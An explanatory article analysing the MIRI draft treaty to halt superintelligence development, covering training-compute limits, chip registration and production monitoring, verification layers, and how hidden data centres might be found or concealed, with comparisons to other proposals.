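The most detailed plan for compiling such a list is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that Peter Barnett and three other MIRI researchers published in November 2025. It is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The drafters think the halt might have to last decades, until researchers know how to build such a system safely.

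They accept that the political will does not exist, and think that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to stop. They offer the text as a goal and suggest less demanding first steps, such as tracking chips and sharing the locations of large data centres.

The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council. They would be its only members at first, and either could block any decision. A technical body would keep the register and coordinate inspections. Countries that joined the agreement could buy and use AI chips under supervision, while those outside it mostly could not. The Secure Chips Agreement contains a similar bargain.

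### Limits on training

Article IV bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. At the speed the drafters assume, 25,000 H100s would reach that limit in about 11 hours. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times that many operations. People could keep using existing models, but they could not retrain one with more than 10²³ operations. Developers would have to report any run above 10²² operations in advance, let officials see the code and data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

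Other proposals would allow much larger training runs. According to a comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten, the Pause Button proposal would ban runs above 10²⁵ operations, while two others, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, would set the limit at 10²⁷. The MIRI drafters would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They chose a low limit partly because better algorithms will make future models of the same size more capable.

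### Article V: moving chips to known sites

Article V covers any group of connected chips with more computing power or more memory than 16 H100s. The memory limit covers chips that are slow at arithmetic but good at running large models, which a count in H100-equivalents alone would underrate. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A single Nvidia GB200 NVL72 rack is over the limit.

The drafters chose 16 because of how long training would take:

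**Training time = operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip)**

They assume that each H100 runs at half its peak 8-bit speed, or about 990 trillion operations a second. Sixteen of them would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. An owner with 16 unmonitored chips could therefore do a training run large enough to need approval, but a banned one would be impractical.

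Members would have 120 days to find every larger group of chips, move it to a declared site and register it. The register would list each group's location, the type and number of chips, any serial numbers, and how the chips are connected. Members would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials had overseen its destruction, so owners couldn't hide working chips by reporting them as broken.

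Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller groups of chips might have to move them into a shared building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach every site from an international airport within 12 hours.

The drafters want the chips in known places because today's chips are not secure enough for inspectors to monitor remotely. An owner could refuse to install the monitoring software or tamper with it. The drafters expect that developing good enough security features will take two to five years, and adding them to existing chips will take one to two more. Keeping chips in a few places also makes them easier to shut down if a member breaks the agreement.

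### Article VI: watching production

Inspectors would follow new chips through every stage of production, from the high-bandwidth memory and logic chips through testing, packaging and server assembly. If they could not monitor a factory, it would have to stop making AI chips. This would apply to Huawei's suppliers in China as well as TSMC.

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status would make signing the treaty difficult. It does not belong to the NPT, yet it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear plants under an arrangement that also involves the United States. The drafters suggest a similar arrangement for its chip factories.

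The technical body would normally approve sales of AI chips between members. Sales of chipmaking machines would need the agreement of the whole Executive Council, because machines stay useful for much longer than chips. The drafters mainly worry that a country could join, build up a chip industry and then leave. The Council could also cap the number of chips made each year to prevent any member from accumulating a large surplus.

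The technical body would normally deny non-members both chips and the machines that make them, though it could make exceptions. Non-members could still rent chips in member countries, where inspectors would monitor their use.

### Article VII: checking what chips do

At the declared sites, inspectors would use tamper-proof cameras and measure power, heat and network traffic. Owners would declare what their chips were computing, and inspectors could rerun some of the work to check the declarations. If none of this gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

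The drafters chose monitoring so that people could keep using existing AI services, although destroying all AI chips would be simpler to verify. Connecting the chips with slow cables is one way to allow this use while making large-scale training impractical, because training with 2025 methods needs far more communication between chips than running a finished model does.

The drafters considered it much easier to check that nobody is training a new model than to check what an existing one is doing. They thought this difficulty was acceptable in August 2025 because existing models did not seem able to contribute much to building a superintelligence. Models have improved a lot since then, so inspectors today might need to monitor both training and the use of existing models.

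Military and intelligence data centres would get more automated checks and fewer visits from foreigners. The drafters admit that other members might see this as unfair. Inspectors would also have less direct access to the sites where a government could most easily hide a secret project.

### Finding chips already sold

Some advocates of chip tracking would focus on new chips, since old ones will soon make up a small share of the world's computing power. The MIRI drafters reply that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, not their share.

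Each government would first require owners by law to report their chips. It would then compare the reports with several years of sales records from chip designers, server makers and distributors. If a company reported 1,200 chips but the records showed it had bought 2,000, inspectors could ask about the other 800. Officials would also interview people who build and maintain data centres, including technicians who install cooling systems.

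The draft also includes some less obvious methods. Governments could buy chips from small owners, or offer those owners subsidised electricity at a monitored site. They could also pay for broken chips to stop anyone from repairing them in secret. Police could pose as buyers or sellers to catch illegal traders. Chip designers could combine location tracking with important security updates to encourage owners to install the tracking.

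Sales records are less useful for finding smuggled chips because they may lead only to a shell company. The drafters thought smugglers had already taken 100,000 to 1 million H100s to China, a range that includes Epoch AI's later median estimate. Chinese police would probably have to find most of these chips.

Other members would also need to know that China was not hiding chips, and China would need the same assurance about the United States. A government could file a false report, as North Korea did with its plutonium. The treaty would therefore rely on foreign intelligence agencies and on whistleblowers, who would get protection from retaliation and an offer of asylum. Inspectors would also visit places that use unusual amounts of electricity, such as aluminium smelters, to check that nobody had turned them into data centres.

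### How large a data centre could stay hidden

The drafters consider sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents hard to hide, and think intelligence agencies could probably find those with around 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000. Koopmanschap and Barten examined the same question separately. Koopmanschap has no obvious reason to exaggerate how hard detection is, because the Pause Button proposal he co-wrote would also depend on it.

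Cooling equipment is much of the reason larger sites are easier to spot. A site with 10,000 H100s fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs large chillers or cooling towers. It would stand out because only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 H100s could use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and a site with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

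| Site, in H100-equivalents | Time to do 10²⁴ operations | Drafters' target for monitoring it | Koopmanschap and Barten on finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Difficult to conceal, but possible |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Mostly detectable, unless someone hides it |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Hard to tell from ordinary buildings |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | No distinctive features outside |
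| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Not assessed |

The two groups broadly agree about sites that nobody has tried to hide. However, the 10,000 figure rests on one study, in which a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better, but a government could do more to hide a site than the owners in that study did. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

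Electricity records would help, but they have gaps too. At least several hundred data centres use more than 10 megawatts, and so do many factories and cryptocurrency mines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an earlier MIRI paper by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. It notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce that much, so a government might be able to power a secret site without the public grid.

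Sales data give a rough upper limit on the number of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for after investigators had traced as many as they could. Running 1% of those in one hidden building could break the training ban in little more than a day. The draft's limit of 16 chips is therefore far below what outsiders could verify with satellites or electricity records.

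The treaty's timetable is also inconsistent. Article V gives members 120 days to register every group above 16 H100-equivalents, but the appendix on finding chips allows two years for the smallest groups. The longer period seems more realistic. Most chips are in a few large data centres that inspectors would reach first, which makes the delay less important.

If a member suspected a hidden site, it could ask for a challenge inspection, which would have to begin within 24 hours. But the Executive Council would have to approve the inspection unanimously, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. Partly for this reason, both countries would keep their own intelligence operations, and each would presumably treat the other's veto as a sign of guilt.

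### Checking without a complete count

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes verifying only those uses by countries that involve thousands of chips over several months. Owners of large groups of chips would declare what they own and what they use it for, but would not necessarily have to list every chip. Baker, Kulp and colleagues think a register would make checking easier but is not strictly necessary.

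Inspectors would have to establish that the declared work is what the chips did, that it follows the rules, that the same data centres did no other large jobs, and that nobody has a large hidden stock of chips. A cheat would evade whichever check was weakest. If inspectors had a 90% chance of spotting a false report about a known data centre but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden one, a cheat would build a hidden one, and the system would be only 30% effective.

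Baker and colleagues propose six layers, each of which could in principle do all four jobs if it worked well enough.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips sign records of the programs and data they use | Skilled attackers could probably defeat today's features |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data that passes between chips | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
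| Sensors | Meters estimate how much the chips computed, and inspectors rerun part of the declared work | Small hidden jobs fall within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations in confidence | A government might pick only loyal staff |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Governments use spies and intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

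The first three layers need years of work. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 security flaws in its own and AMD's technologies for protecting data during computation. Replacing 4 million insecure H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, so Baker and colleagues are also interested in devices that owners could attach to existing chips.

The last three layers could start much sooner, and they work better because large AI projects need many people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google 1,254 for its Gemini models. But the layers are less independent than they look, because a small, carefully chosen team might defeat all three at once. Such a team could become even smaller as AI takes over more engineering work.

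Baker and colleagues still need a way to rule out hidden stocks. They suggest checking who owns random samples of chips and where they are, from factory to disposal, or building chips that won't run without approval. They treat satellite images and searches for undeclared sites only as extra help, because a determined government could get around them, for example by putting a data centre underwater, although the few companies that know how to build one might expose it.

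Baker and colleagues' approach allows for more error than MIRI's. If the sensors at a site with 100,000 H100s had an error of 2%, they could miss the work of 2,000 chips. At the speed the MIRI drafters assume, those chips would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about six days, and ten times that in two months. The approach would therefore work better with a much higher limit.

The two groups also have different goals. Baker and colleagues doubt that anyone can keep a given AI capability out of reach indefinitely, because chips and algorithms keep improving. They want to give governments time to understand the newest models and prepare defences before others can match those models. The MIRI drafters reply that some dangers, possibly including biological weapons, may be too hard to defend against, so they would try to slow the improvement itself by restricting research on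 algorithms and chips.

### Whether 16 chips is the right limit

A limit of 16 would affect many organisations with no interest in superintelligence. A university in Brazil that trained a model on 16 H100s for eight days would need permission from both American and Chinese inspectors, and either could refuse. *A Narrow Path* would start regulating at the equivalent of about 100 H100s and *Keep the Future Human* at about 1,000.

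The drafters answer that very few individuals own more than 16 H100s. This is true now, but performance per dollar has been rising by 49% a year. If that continued for five years, the same computing power would cost about $68,000 instead of $500,000. The restrictions on chip research are meant to slow this trend. The technical body could also change the limit, but the drafters expect that it might have to lower the limit to 8.

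The threshold of 16 is already too high to stop an unmonitored group from running a leading downloadable model, since 13 H100s have enough memory to hold a model with a trillion parameters. The drafters accept this because they don't consider current models dangerous enough to justify searching for every small group of chips, and because people already have copies of them.

### Intrusion and lost benefits

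Inspectors would see training code and data, and governments would interview researchers and track where they work. The drafters acknowledge that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers. They consider the alternative worse, because whoever controlled a superintelligence could gain permanent power over everyone else. That reply will persuade only people who expect superintelligence fairly soon.

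Some of the intrusion is avoidable. Under the draft, inspectors could not take data or storage devices away from a training site. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors run their tests in a building that both sides help to secure. The inspectors would supply and operate the computers inside, and the inspected country would control what left the building. It might release only a pass or fail result, so the inspectors could not steal the model.

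The agreement would also prevent some useful AI. Developers could not train more capable general models, and some chips might sit idle because nobody could verify how they were being used. The agreement would allow exceptions for specific uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, even above the training limit. A company that wanted to build a better general assistant for doctors would probably not qualify, because the same improvements could lead towards superintelligence.

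### Training across many small sites

Someone could try to stay below the limit by spreading the work over many buildings. A hundred groups of 16 H100s would reach 10²⁴ operations in about a week if they worked together as efficiently as chips in one data centre. Slow internet links between the groups would make the training take longer, but researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication.

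The draft treats chips that work together over a network as one group, wherever they are, so this would be illegal. It also restricts research into such methods. Neither rule would help inspectors find the chips, and sampling a register would not reveal chips missing from it. Inspectors would have a better chance through the people who installed the chips and through sales records, since the hundred groups would contain 1,600 H100s worth about $50 million. Baker and colleagues also think whistleblowers and tracking chips from the factory would still work against scattered sites, while satellites and searches would not.

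### Building up and leaving

A member could also follow the rules for years, collect chips and then withdraw. Article XV requires 12 months' notice, during which the country must give up its larger groups of chips and its chipmaking machines, or make them permanently unusable. A country planning to build a superintelligence would have little reason to comply. It could expel the inspectors and, with 100,000 H100s, complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days.

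The other members could respond with sanctions, and Article XII would also allow cyberattacks, seizures and, as a last resort, military strikes. These threats might deter a small country, but they are much less credible against the United States or China, because a strike on either could start a nuclear war.

The drafters list stronger safeguards that members could add. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips, or use offline licensing that requires several countries' approval. They could also keep important data centres in third countries, which could seize the chips if the owner withdrew. Each option would give foreign governments power over a country's computing, and the switches could also be hacked. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any shutdown. This would make abuse harder but slow the response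 to a country that needed only 12 days.
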